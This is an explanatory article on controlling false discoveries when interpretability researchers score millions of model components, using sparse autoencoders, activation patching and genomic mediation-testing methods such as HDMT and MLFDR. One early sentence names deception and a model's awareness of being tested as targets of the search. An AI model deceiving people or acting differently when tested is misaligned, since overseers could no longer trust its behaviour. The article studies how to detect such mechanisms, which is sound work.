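# Controlling False Discoveries When Searching for Safety-Relevant Mechanisms Among Millions of Model Components

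## What is being searched for inside a model, and what is a false discovery?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. The developers of a large language model, a network that learns to predict text, design the training process but not the mechanisms that come out of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that in almost all cases the developers do not understand these mechanisms.

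Some researchers search models for mechanisms that matter for safety, such as those behind deception or a model's awareness that it is being tested. They score thousands or millions of internal parts and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some of these will not do what the researchers think they do, and those are false discoveries. Geneticists had the same problem earlier, when they began testing hundreds of thousands of places on human DNA at once.

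### Components, latents and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and neurons, grouped in blocks called MLPs, process each token by itself. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. Heads, neurons and whole layers are components, meaning parts that a researcher can score or alter.

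Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network gives each concept a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap, so it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the overlapping directions apart. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on the activations of the big one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard recipe. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f(x) that consists almost entirely of zeros. A decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of f(x) as the weights. Training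 minimises

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f(x)),

where λ is the price of each extra entry. One entry together with its direction is a latent. Many papers say "feature" instead, but that word also means the concept that the latent is supposed to capture, and the two need not coincide. For the model Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and aimed for only 80 or 160 of them to be active on a typical token. To interpret a latent, a researcher usually reads the texts on which it is active and guesses what they have in common.

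An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a search among its latents can miss whatever the SAE failed to capture. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. When the rebuilt activations replaced the originals, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

The search is still very large. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Each SAE has up to about 256,000 latents, and the biggest model has at least 54 layers, which makes more than 40 million latents in one model. Circuits add further candidates. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the part of the model that carries out some behaviour. Scoring connections as well as components makes the search much larger, since a thousand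 components already form nearly half a million pairs.

### Activation patching

The standard way to test whether a component matters is to change it and observe the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the technique with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt as a baseline. In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites a single component's activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", the component carried information about the landmark, or at least something the answer depends on.

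Researchers measure this by comparing the model's raw scores (its logits) for the two answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the first run, trails by 4 in the second and leads by 2 in the third. The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points that separate the first two runs, so the component scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original lead.

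One can also patch in the other direction, by putting a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run. The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions test different properties. Restoring the answer shows that a component is sufficient for it, while breaking the answer shows that the component is necessary. If two heads each carry the landmark independently, restoring either one brings "Paris" back, but corrupting only one doesn't break the answer, because the other still works.

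Each patched run tests one component, so testing forty million latents would take forty million runs for every pair of prompts. Researchers therefore often begin with attribution patching, an approximation that scores every component in a few passes.

Researchers then have to decide which scores count as findings. Zhang and Nanda patched the 144 attention heads of the small model GPT-2, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every detected head belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, but many heads in that circuit went undetected. Different heads stood out depending on whether the researchers disturbed the prompt by swapping names or by adding random noise. With noise, one head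 that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt performance.

The two-standard-deviation rule is reasonable for searching 144 heads when the answer is already known, but it doesn't specify an error rate. If the scores were normally distributed noise, about 4.5% would pass, which is six or seven of 144 heads and some 45,000 of a million latents.

### The same search in genomics

Cells attach small chemical tags to DNA at positions called CpG sites. This tagging, called methylation, can affect how active a gene is, and smoking alters it. In *Hypomethylation of smoking-related genes is associated with future lung cancer*, Fasanelli, Baglietto and colleagues (2015) investigated whether smoking causes lung cancer partly through such changes. They measured methylation at roughly 450,000 sites in stored blood from 132 Norwegian women who later developed lung cancer and 132 who did not. The strongest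 link with cancer was at a site labelled cg05575921, in the gene AHRR, where an earlier study had found 19% less methylation in smokers than in people who had never smoked. They estimated that about 31% of the extra risk from smoking passed through this one site (95% confidence interval 18% to 46%).

In the vocabulary of mediation analysis, smoking is the exposure, methylation at the site is the mediator and lung cancer is the outcome. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing*, set out the usual model for measurements on a continuous scale, which consists of two regressions:

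mediator = α × exposure + confounders + noise

outcome = β × mediator + direct effect × exposure + confounders + noise

The alpha path, α, is the effect of the exposure on the mediator. The beta path, β, is the effect of the mediator on the outcome when the exposure is held fixed. Their product, αβ, is the indirect effect, the part of the exposure's effect that passes through the mediator. If an exposure raises a mediator by 2 units, and each unit raises the outcome by 3, the indirect effect is 6. There is no mediation when α is zero, β is zero, or both are, and having more than one such case complicates the testing.

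The product has this causal meaning only under strong assumptions. The exposure and the mediator must not interact in their effect on the outcome. The researchers must have measured every confounder, meaning every outside factor that influences two of the three variables. The exposure must also not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

Activation patching fits the same scheme closely, and Zhang and Nanda give "causal mediation analysis" as another name for it. The swap of one landmark for the other is the exposure, the component is the mediator, and the model's answer is the outcome. Researchers in both fields search a very long list of candidates, many of them correlated and most of them presumably doing nothing, and keep the few that stand out. The main difference is that an interpretability researcher can overwrite the mediator's activation, whereas epidemiologists can't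 reset one CpG site in a volunteer and observe whether the volunteer gets cancer, so they rely on regression and on those assumptions.

### Counting errors across a million tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the candidate has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. When there is no effect, p still falls below 0.05 in one test out of twenty.

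A 5% false-positive rate is tolerable for a single test. But if a million candidates are tested and none has a real effect, about 50,000 will still pass. Suppose instead that 100 of the million have real effects and the test detects 80 of them. The other 999,900 candidates produce about 49,995 false positives, so 99.8% of the discoveries are false.

*Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) defines several ways to set a limit on errors. Let R be the number of candidates a study reports and V the number of those that are false.

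- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1.
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R in one particular study, or 0 if the study reports nothing.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, its average over many imaginary repetitions of the study.

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a million tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. If each test has at most that chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of those chances, which is 0.05. The same threshold, p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, is conventional in genome-wide association studies, which look for links between common genetic variants and a trait. The review *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* traces it to a proposal by Risch and Merikangas,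 based on a million independent tests.

Such a strict threshold misses many real effects. Chen and colleagues simulated a threshold ten times looser. Of the additional findings it let through, 18% were false in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% in studies of more than 120,000. They conclude that the strict threshold suits findings that need expensive follow-up, such as building an animal model, while a looser one can be used when a few more false leads would do little harm.

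Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the share of errors instead of the chance of a single one. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of (k/m) × q, where m is the number of tests and q is the FDR that one is willing to accept. It then finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and rejects the null hypothesis for that candidate and all those above it in the list. With ten invented p-values and q = 0.05:

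| Rank k | p-value | Limit (k/10 × 0.05) | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | no |

The largest rank within its limit is 5, so the procedure reports the first five candidates, including number 4, which missed its own limit. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005, would report only the first, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would report six. If all ten candidates were null, an average of 0.24 of them would pass a cutoff of 0.024, which is 4.8% of the five that did pass.

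The FDR is the average of the FDP across studies, so the FDP in a single study can be much higher. If there is nothing to find, every discovery is false, and the FDP is 0 when there are no discoveries and 1 otherwise. Keeping the FDR at 5% then means that up to one such study in twenty produces a list that is entirely wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that the FDR and the FWER are equal in this case.

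The procedure also requires the tests to be independent or, in a particular technical sense, positively correlated. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any correlation, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. For the ten p-values above, this divisor is about 2.9, and only the first candidate survives. For a million tests, it is about 14.

### Three ways to be wrong

All of these corrections deal with candidates that have no link to the outcome but appear linked to it in one dataset by chance. Such a candidate will usually fail when tested again on fresh data.

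An association can also be real without being causal, and fresh data will not show that it isn't causal. In the smoking study, for example, Fasanelli and colleagues confirmed the link between the methylation site cg05575921 and lung cancer in 664 further pairs of patients and controls. A later Norwegian study, *Assessing the role of genome-wide DNA methylation*, estimated that 51% of smoking's effect passes through the site, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 100%.

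Battram, Richmond and colleagues (2019), in *Appraising the causal relevance of DNA methylation for risk of lung cancer*, then tested the causal claim by Mendelian randomization. This method uses genetic variants that slightly raise or lower methylation. People inherit these variants at conception, regardless of whether they later smoke, so if methylation at a site causes cancer, carriers should have a different cancer risk. They started with 16 sites that had passed an FDR threshold of 5%, found usable variants for 14, and tested those in 29,863 patients and 55,586 controls. They had more than 99% power to detect effects as large as the original associations, but found little evidence that any of the 14 sites, including cg05575921, plays a causal role.

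The most likely explanation is that smoking lowers methylation at the site and separately causes cancer. This fits with the association nearly disappearing among people who had never smoked. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the measurements came from blood rather than lung tissue and the genetic instruments for cg05575921 did not replicate in a second dataset. But *Epigenome-wide association study of whole blood gene expression in Framingham Heart Study* also reports no causal link with lung cancer for a different site in the same gene.

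Patching gives interpretability researchers some protection here because it is an intervention, but much of their searching involves no intervention. A common shortcut is to compare activations on two kinds of text and keep the latents that differ most, which finds only associations. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept off a model's activations, also find only associations.

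The third kind of error is in the label. A latent may respond differently to two kinds of text, or even change the model's answers, and still have the wrong name. For example, a latent that detects the word "wait" will look like a reasoning latent, because models write "wait" when they reason. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that seem to represent reasoning. They compared text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and kept the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in activation. They then inserted the few words or short phrases that most activated each latent into text with no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

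For the latents that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No latent met all of their criteria. The criteria are strict, since a latent must not respond to stock phrases and must still activate when reasoning is completely reworded. Someone with a looser definition of "represents reasoning" might accept a few latents, but would still have to explain why inserting a handful of words activates so many of the others.

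## How do you test a million candidate mediators at once?

A candidate is a mediator only if its alpha path and its beta path are both real. The hypothesis of no mediation is therefore a composite null, meaning that it covers several different situations:

- Alpha only: smoking changes methylation at the site, say, but the site has no influence on the lungs.
- Beta only: the site influences the lungs, but smoking leaves it alone.
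- Neither: smoking doesn't affect the site and the site doesn't affect the lungs.

In a genome-wide study, almost every candidate has neither path. The standard mediation tests don't use this fact, so they miss many real mediators.

### Why the standard tests find so little

Every method in this section starts from the estimates of α and β that the two regressions give for each candidate. Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives two z-scores, Zα and Zβ, with p-values pα and pβ. A z-score of 3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0027.

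The Sobel test, from 1982, divides the estimated product αβ by an approximate standard error. In terms of z-scores, and ignoring the sign, the result is

T = Zα × Zβ / √(Zα² + Zβ²).

The test then compares T with a standard normal distribution. This works in large samples if exactly one path is real. For example, when Zβ is very large, T is nearly equal to Zα, which is standard normal if there is no alpha path. But the standard error formula approximates the product αβ by a straight line, and this approximation fails when α and β are both zero, because the line's slope is zero there. As Du and colleagues explain, in that case T has a standard deviation of 1/2 instead of 1. A candidate with T = 2 is then four standard deviations out and should have a p-value of about 0.00006, but the Sobel test gives it 0.046.

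The joint significance test, or MaxP test, is simpler. Mediation requires both paths to exist, so the test uses the larger of their two p-values, p_max, as the p-value for mediation. If one path is strong and the other is missing, the strong path's p-value is close to zero, so p_max is the missing path's p-value. It falls below a threshold t with probability t, as a p-value should. If both paths are missing, both p-values must fall below t by chance, which has probability t² when they are independent. At t = 0.001, such a candidate passes one time in a million instead of one time in a thousand.

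Sobel's test is always the more cautious of the two. If both z-scores are 3, p_max is 0.0027 while the Sobel p-value is 0.034.

Being too cautious sounds harmless, but it is expensive when most candidates have neither path. Take 1,000,000 invented candidates and keep those with p_max below 0.001:

| True state | Candidates | Chance of passing | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither path | 970,000 | 0.000001 | about 1 |
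| One path | 29,000 | at most 0.001 | at most 29 |
| Both paths | 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 |

At most 30 or so of the roughly 630 findings are false, so the FDP is near 5%, which most researchers would accept. But someone who treats p_max as an ordinary p-value expects a million tests to produce 1,000 false positives at this threshold, more than the total number of findings, and concludes that the list is worthless. To reach an FDR of 5% by that calculation, they would have to lower the threshold to about 0.00003 or less, and they would miss many of the 600 true mediators.

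Almost all the false positives come from the 29,000 candidates with exactly one path, even though 33 times as many candidates have neither path. Any method that corrects the calculation has to estimate, directly or indirectly, how many one-path candidates there are.

### Correcting the null distribution

Dai and colleagues built their method, high-dimensional mediation testing (HDMT), on exactly the arithmetic in the table. It keeps p_max as the test statistic but replaces the uniform null distribution with a mixture. In the form that Du and colleagues use, the corrected p-value is

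p = (share with one path) × p_max + (share with neither path) × p_max².

In the example, a candidate with p_max = 0.001 gets 0.029 × 0.001 + 0.97 × 0.000001, or about 0.00003. A million times 0.00003 is 30, which is less than 5% of 630, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure now accepts the 630 findings at an FDR of 5%.

The shares are unknown, but one can estimate them from the p-values, and the estimates improve with more candidates. P-values for missing paths spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas those for real paths cluster near 0. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5 therefore belong to missing paths, and doubling their number estimates how many paths are missing. A candidate with neither path has a one in four chance that both its p-values exceed 0.5, so one can estimate the number of such candidates by counting the pairs above 0.5 and multiplying by four.

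HDMT also corrects for small studies, where a real path doesn't always produce a tiny p-value. One-path candidates then pass less often than the formula assumes (hence "at most 29" in the table). HDMT estimates how often real paths clear the threshold and scales down the one-path term accordingly.

JT-comp avoids estimating the shares. Huang (2019), in *Genome-wide analyses of sparse mediation effects under composite null hypotheses*, proposed it as a test on the product Zα × Zβ. Let F be the probability that the product of two standard normal variables is at least this far from zero. If no candidate had either path, F would be the right p-value. Real paths make the z-scores more spread out, so JT-comp measures the standard deviations of Zα and Zβ across all candidates, sα and sβ, and computes

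p = F(product / sβ) + F(product / sα) − F(product).

When there are no real paths, both standard deviations are 1 and the formula reduces to F(product). As real paths become more common or stronger, the standard deviations grow, the rescaled products shrink and the p-value rises. Huang used the test to look for methylation sites that mediate the effect of socioeconomic status on body fat, and found four at an FDR below 20%. Existing methods had found none.

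The formula is an approximation that assumes weak effects. It becomes less accurate with more data because z-scores grow with the size of the study. Huang advises checking that the variances of both sets of z-scores are below 1.5.

DACT, the divide-aggregate composite-null test, computes a p-value for each of the three situations and averages them, weighting each by the estimated share of candidates in that situation. If only the beta path exists, the right p-value is pα, which tests for an alpha path. If only the alpha path exists, it is pβ, and if neither exists, it is p_max².

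An average of p-values is not generally a p-value. Suppose the 29,000 one-path candidates split evenly between the two kinds, and a candidate has pα = 0.001 and pβ close to zero. HDMT gives it 0.00003, which is the chance that a randomly chosen null candidate would score as well. DACT gives about half of that. The DACT average is still approximately a p-value when one of the three situations accounts for nearly all candidates. Otherwise, DACT fits a null distribution to the observed scores, and Du and colleagues point out that nobody has established how close the fitted distribution is to the true one. A later version, MDACT, calculates the null distribution numerically.

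### Ranking candidates by the probability that they are null

HDMT changes the threshold but still ranks candidates by p_max, smallest first. *Powerful large scale inference in high dimensional mediation analysis* (Roy and Zhang, 2026) introduces a method, MLFDR, that changes the ranking as well as the threshold. MLFDR uses the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a candidate is not a mediator, given its estimated α and β.

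The method assumes that the candidates come from four groups (neither path, alpha only, beta only, both) and that the real effects in each direction follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. An expectation-maximisation algorithm then estimates the unknowns by alternating between calculating each candidate's probability of belonging to each group and adjusting the groups' sizes and shapes to match, until the estimates stop changing. A candidate's local false discovery rate is the probability that it belongs to one of the three null groups, which are all the groups except "both".

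MLFDR chooses a cutoff by sorting the candidates by their probability of being false, lowest first, and adding them to a list for as long as the list's average probability stays within the target. Suppose the five best candidates have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.20. The running averages are 0.01, 0.015, 0.023, 0.04 and 0.072, so at a target of 5% the list stops after four. The fourth candidate is included despite its 9% chance of being false because the first three keep the average below 5%.

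The new ranking helps most when real effects tend to have the same sign, which a two-sided p-value discards. If most real beta paths are negative, a positive estimate is weaker evidence than a negative one of the same size, and MLFDR accounts for this.

Roy and Zhang compared MLFDR with HDMT and MDACT in simulated studies with 1,000 candidates and 100 or 300 samples. In the dense setting, 20% of the candidates were mediators, 40% had only one path and 40% had neither. In the sparse setting, 2% were mediators, 10% had only one path and 88% had neither. All three methods controlled the FDR satisfactorily. MLFDR had the highest power, which is the share of true mediators a method detects. It improved on HDMT's power by an average of 12.23% in the dense setting and 8.51% in the sparse setting, and on MDACT's by 10.83% and 7.47%.

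These simulations suit MLFDR rather well. The effects came from normal distributions, as the method assumes, with the beta effects shifted in one direction. Even the "sparse" setting is much denser than a typical genome-wide study.

MLFDR's advantage varied on real data. In 495 prostate cancer samples, Roy and Zhang tested 69,602 combinations of a genetic variant, a methylation site and a gene. At an FDR of 1%, HDMT found 137, MDACT 180 and MLFDR 187. They attribute MLFDR's small gain over MDACT to effects that were roughly symmetric around zero. In 379 lung tumours, with smoking as the exposure and 319,761 pairs of a methylation site and a gene, HDMT found 13, MDACT 25 and MLFDR 44. Nobody knows how many of the additional pairs are real. To check for false positives, Roy and Zhang shuffled the samples in 1,000 of the lung tests, which removed any real effects. Over 100 shuffles, HDMT and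 MLFDR reported findings about as rarely as they should, while MDACT reported them too often at strict FDR levels.

### Screening first

Another approach is to discard hopeless candidates before testing, so that the correction for multiple testing covers fewer candidates. But if researchers select promising candidates and then test them on the same data without accounting for the selection, they get too many false positives.

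The structure of mediation mostly avoids this problem. *On optimal two‐stage testing of multiple mediators* (Djordjilović, Hemerik and Thoresen, 2022) analyses ScreenMin, a procedure that keeps a candidate if the smaller of its two p-values is below a screening threshold c. It then tests the larger one against 0.05 divided by the number of survivors, to hold the FWER at 5%. A candidate with a strong beta path and no alpha path passes the screen because pβ is tiny. Since pα is independent of pβ, passing the screen reveals nothing about pα, and the second test is as valid as it would be without the screen.

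Djordjilović and colleagues show that this reasoning can fail when the real path is weak. A candidate may then pass the first threshold because the missing path's p-value was small by luck, so only the real path's p-value still has to fall below the second threshold. With ten candidates, each with one real path whose average z-score is 2, the standard choice c = 0.05 / (number of candidates) gives a FWER of 5.5% instead of 5%. In simulations with 200 such candidates and somewhat stronger paths, the FWER reached 5.62%.

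One can correct this small excess by using the largest threshold c for which c times the number of survivors is at most 0.05, for both screening and testing. In the same simulations, this adaptive threshold gave a FWER of 4.86%. It was also nearly as powerful as the best possible threshold, which one could only calculate by knowing the truth. The exception was when one path was much stronger than the other, in which case the standard threshold did better.

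Djordjilović and colleagues also tried ScreenMin on 149 substances in the blood that might explain a protective effect of eating fish against colorectal adenoma, a precursor of cancer, using data from 129 cases and 129 controls. With the adaptive threshold, 22 substances passed screening and needed a p_max below 0.0022 to be significant, compared with 0.00034 for a Bonferroni correction over all 149. The best candidates had a p_max of 0.0083, so none was significant even at the looser threshold. Screening couldn't help because hardly any of the substances were associated with eating fish (the alpha path), though many were associated with adenoma.

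Controlling the FDR after a screen is harder than controlling the FWER, because the final threshold then depends on the p-values themselves. Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, get round this by rescaling the larger p-value:

rescaled p = (p_max − p_min) / (1 − p_min).

If the two p-values are 0.2 and 0.6, the rescaled value is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, because 0.6 lies halfway between 0.2 and 1. When neither path is real, both p-values are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the smaller one, p_min, is 0.2, the larger one, p_max, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The rescaled value is therefore uniform whatever p_min is, and screening on p_min can't distort its distribution. When one path is real and strong, p_min is nearly zero, so the rescaled value is nearly p_max.

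The first stage converts p_min into 1 − (1 − p_min)², a proper p-value for the hypothesis that neither path exists. It then estimates from the data how many candidates have at least one path and sets a threshold that loses few of them. The second stage applies an ordinary FDR procedure to the rescaled values of the candidates that pass.

Xu and Chan applied the test to the Normative Aging Study, which measured methylation at 484,613 sites in 603 men. The exposure was smoking and the outcome was lung function. They estimated that 99.93% of the sites had neither path. The screen left 3,557 sites, and at an FDR of 5% the second stage reported 23, compared with only 6 if they skipped the screen. They set this beside the findings of other methods from the same p-values:

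| Method | Sites reported |
|---|---|
| Sobel | 1 |
| Joint significance | 5 |
| HDMT, large-sample version | 13 |
| DACT | 19 |
| HDMT, with small-sample correction | 21 |
| MDACT | 21 |
| Two-stage test | 23 |

The longer lists contain all the shorter ones. One of the two sites that only the two-stage test reported already had known links to both smoking and lung function. The only site that all seven methods reported is cg05575921, for which Battram and colleagues found little evidence of a causal role in lung cancer. Their finding doesn't contradict the results here, because the outcome is different, but agreement among seven tests on the same p-values doesn't protect against confounding.

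As an odd side effect, the rescaling favors candidates whose two p-values are close together, as well as those whose p-values are both small. With 3,557 survivors and 23 findings, the cutoff for the rescaled value is roughly 0.0003. A site with p-values of 0.0020 and 0.0022 would pass, while a site with p-values of 0.0000001 and 0.0005 would not, although most people would find the second site more convincing. The FDR guarantee still holds for the list as a whole, but anyone choosing a few sites from it for expensive follow-up should also look at the original p-values.

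### How the methods compare

Du and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, simulating 100,000 candidates in studies of 200, 500 or 1,000 people. To measure false positives, they used 2,000 datasets with no mediators for each setting. In the sparse version, 99.8% of candidates had neither path, 0.1% had only the first and 0.1% had only the second. In the dense version, these three cases were about equally common. They compared the Sobel test, joint significance, JT-comp, HDMT, DACT and their own Sobel-comp, which tests Sobel's statistic against a mixture null like HDMT's.

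In the sparse datasets, the Sobel and joint significance tests were far too conservative, as the theory predicts. HDMT and Sobel-comp came close to the intended error rate except at the strictest thresholds. JT-comp produced far too many false positives at those thresholds. With 200 people, weak effects and a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it produced 15.4 times as many as intended, and the excess was much larger with 1,000 people. Du and colleagues print ratios of 21.9 for HDMT and 1.5 for DACT, but in the text they describe DACT as inflated and HDMT as close to target, so the labels are probably swapped. The DACT software failed to run in some settings. In the dense datasets, only HDMT kept the intended rate throughout.

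Xu and Chan also found that DACT produced too many false discoveries. They simulated 10,000 candidates, of which 1% to 20% were true mediators, with a target FDR of 20%. The two-stage test's FDR stayed close to the target, and HDMT's was usually below it. The two-stage test detected more mediators than the other methods when only 1% of candidates were true mediators, and otherwise about as many as HDMT and MDACT.

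There is less agreement about HDMT when mediators are common. Roy and Zhang (2024) warned in *Powerful Large-scale Inference in High Dimensional Mediation Analysis*, an earlier version of the MLFDR paper, that both HDMT and DACT can control the FDR poorly in dense settings, but the 2026 version reports satisfactory control for HDMT in every simulation. Together with Du and colleagues' results, this makes HDMT the safest of the older methods, though it misses some mediators.

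To compare power, Du and colleagues used their knowledge of which candidates were true mediators to set every method's threshold at an actual FDR of 5%. The Sobel test then performed exactly as well as Sobel-comp, and joint significance exactly as well as HDMT, because the corrections don't change the order of the candidates. The old tests already rank mediators well, and the mixture null adds a reliable way to decide where to cut the list. In a real study, where the true mediators are unknown, that decision can determine whether 5 sites are reported or 21.

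The methods again gave different results on real data from 963 people in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis. Du and colleagues searched 228,088 methylation sites for ones that carry the effect of education on long-term blood sugar. At an FWER of 5%, HDMT and JT-comp found the same two sites, DACT found those and two more, and Sobel-comp found none. The two shared sites appeared to carry 18% and 17% of the effect. But the researchers measured methylation and blood sugar at the same time, so the data can't establish which came first.

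### When the assumptions fail

The factor of t² depends on pα and pβ being independent for a candidate with neither path. Djordjilović and colleagues note that this holds if both regressions are correctly specified. Suppose someone forgets to adjust for the exposure in the outcome regression, and the exposure strongly affects the outcome by some other route. A candidate that happens to correlate with the exposure in this sample will then correlate with the outcome too, so both its p-values will be small. In the extreme case the two p-values are identical, and p_max falls below t with probability t instead of t². The 970,000 candidates with neither path would then produce 970 false positives instead of one, and about 62% of the findings would be false.

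HDMT and DACT also need good estimates of the shares. If the estimate for "neither" is too high, the corrected p-values will be too small. Suppose a researcher concludes that all the candidates in the invented million have neither path. The corrected p-value is then p_max², which allows a much higher threshold t on p_max. At t = 0.005, the researcher expects 25 false positives, but there could be about 169, including 145 from the one-path candidates. If 700 true mediators also pass, the researcher believes the FDP is 3% when it is 19%.

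Such errors are plausible. Xu and Chan report that two standard estimators put the share with neither path in the Normative Aging Study at 99.93% and 100%. For the prostate cancer data, HDMT estimated that 44% of the combinations had exactly one path, while the algorithm in MLFDR estimated 59%, which raises the expected number of false positives at any given threshold by about a third. For the atherosclerosis data, the estimated shares for the three null situations add up to 95.6%, which would leave about 10,000 true mediators among the 228,088 sites. Either nearly all of these are too weak to detect in 963 people or the estimates are inaccurate.

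Estimating the shares should be harder with fewer candidates, but it may not require very many. In *PhyloMed*, Hong, Chen and Tang (2023) used a mixture null to search for groups of gut microbes that carry a treatment's effect, with only about 100 candidates. In simulations with no mediation, their overall test gave false positives 1.7% to 4.5% of the time at a nominal 5% level, so it was still slightly conservative. In an experiment on 48 mice, they found two groups at an FDR of 10% that appeared to carry an effect of antibiotics on body fat, while the Sobel and joint significance tests found none.

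*Joint Mirror Procedure* (Deng, He and Zhang, 2023) estimates the number of false discoveries without using the shares. It counts candidates in p-value ranges where real mediators almost never appear. The p-value of a missing path is as likely to fall above 0.999 as below 0.001. So for every false positive with a missing alpha path, there should be, on average, another candidate with pβ below 0.001 and pα above 0.999. The same holds with the paths exchanged. The invented million contains at most about 31 of these mirror images. The procedure adds 1 to the count for safety and divides by the 630 findings, which gives an estimated FDP of 5.1%. It tightens the threshold step by step until the estimate meets the target. Deng and colleagues prove that this controls the FDR in studies of any size, whereas the guarantees for HDMT, MLFDR and the two-stage test hold only as the data grow without limit.

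The proof still requires the null candidates to be independent, but neighbouring sites on a chromosome are not independent. Du and colleagues state that none of their six methods works when the mediators are correlated. For their own analysis, they kept only sites that were at most weakly correlated.

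## How do genomic methods pick mediators when candidates outnumber samples?

Testing candidates one at a time can mislead when they are correlated. Suppose smoking raises methylation at two sites, A and B, by one unit each. Each unit at A raises the outcome by 3, while B has no effect. Among people who smoke equally, A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. A regression of the outcome on smoking and B, without A, gives B a coefficient of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 because B is correlated with A. Testing each site separately therefore gives indirect effects of 3 through A and 2.4 through B, a total of 5.4, when the true total is 3.

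The alternative is to put all the candidates into one outcome regression:

outcome = β₁ × mediator 1 + β₂ × mediator 2 + ... + direct effect × exposure + confounders + noise

Each β is now the effect of one mediator with the others held fixed, and B's β is zero. The alpha regressions do not change.

A single-candidate regression shows whether a site carries information about the outcome beyond what the exposure gives, while the joint regression shows whether it adds anything to the other sites. Clark-Boucher, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data*, recommend the joint regression because it reduces bias and can be more precise, but they warn against overinterpreting its coefficients. Suppose smoking changes site A, A changes site B, and only B directly affects the lungs. With B held fixed, A has no effect, so its β is zero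 even though the whole effect of smoking passes through it. They therefore call α × β in the joint model a "mediation contribution". It equals the indirect effect through that site only under further assumptions, including that no mediator causes another.

### More unknowns than people

The joint regression has one unknown coefficient β for every candidate. If one person has an outcome of 6 and methylation of 1 at one site and 2 at another, the coefficients (6, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) all give exactly 6, as do infinitely many other pairs. Data on a second person would normally leave only one pair that fits both people, but adding a third site would again allow infinitely many solutions. Clark-Boucher and colleagues had 963 people and 402,339 sites, so ordinary regression could fit every person's outcome perfectly in infinitely many ways, even if no site had any effect.

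Most methods assume that only a few candidates matter. They discard nearly all the candidates, then fit a model to the rest with a penalty on large coefficients.

### HIMA, step by step

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues introduced HIMA (high-dimensional mediation analysis) in *Estimating and testing high-dimensional mediation effects in epigenetic studies* (2016). Several later methods modify HIMA.

HIMA starts with sure independence screening. It estimates β for each candidate separately, ranks the candidates by the size of the estimate and keeps the top 2N/ln(N), where N is the number of people. For N = 300, this is 600/5.70 = 105.2, which *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies* rounds up to 106. If such a study covers 450,000 sites, this screening discards 99.98% of them.

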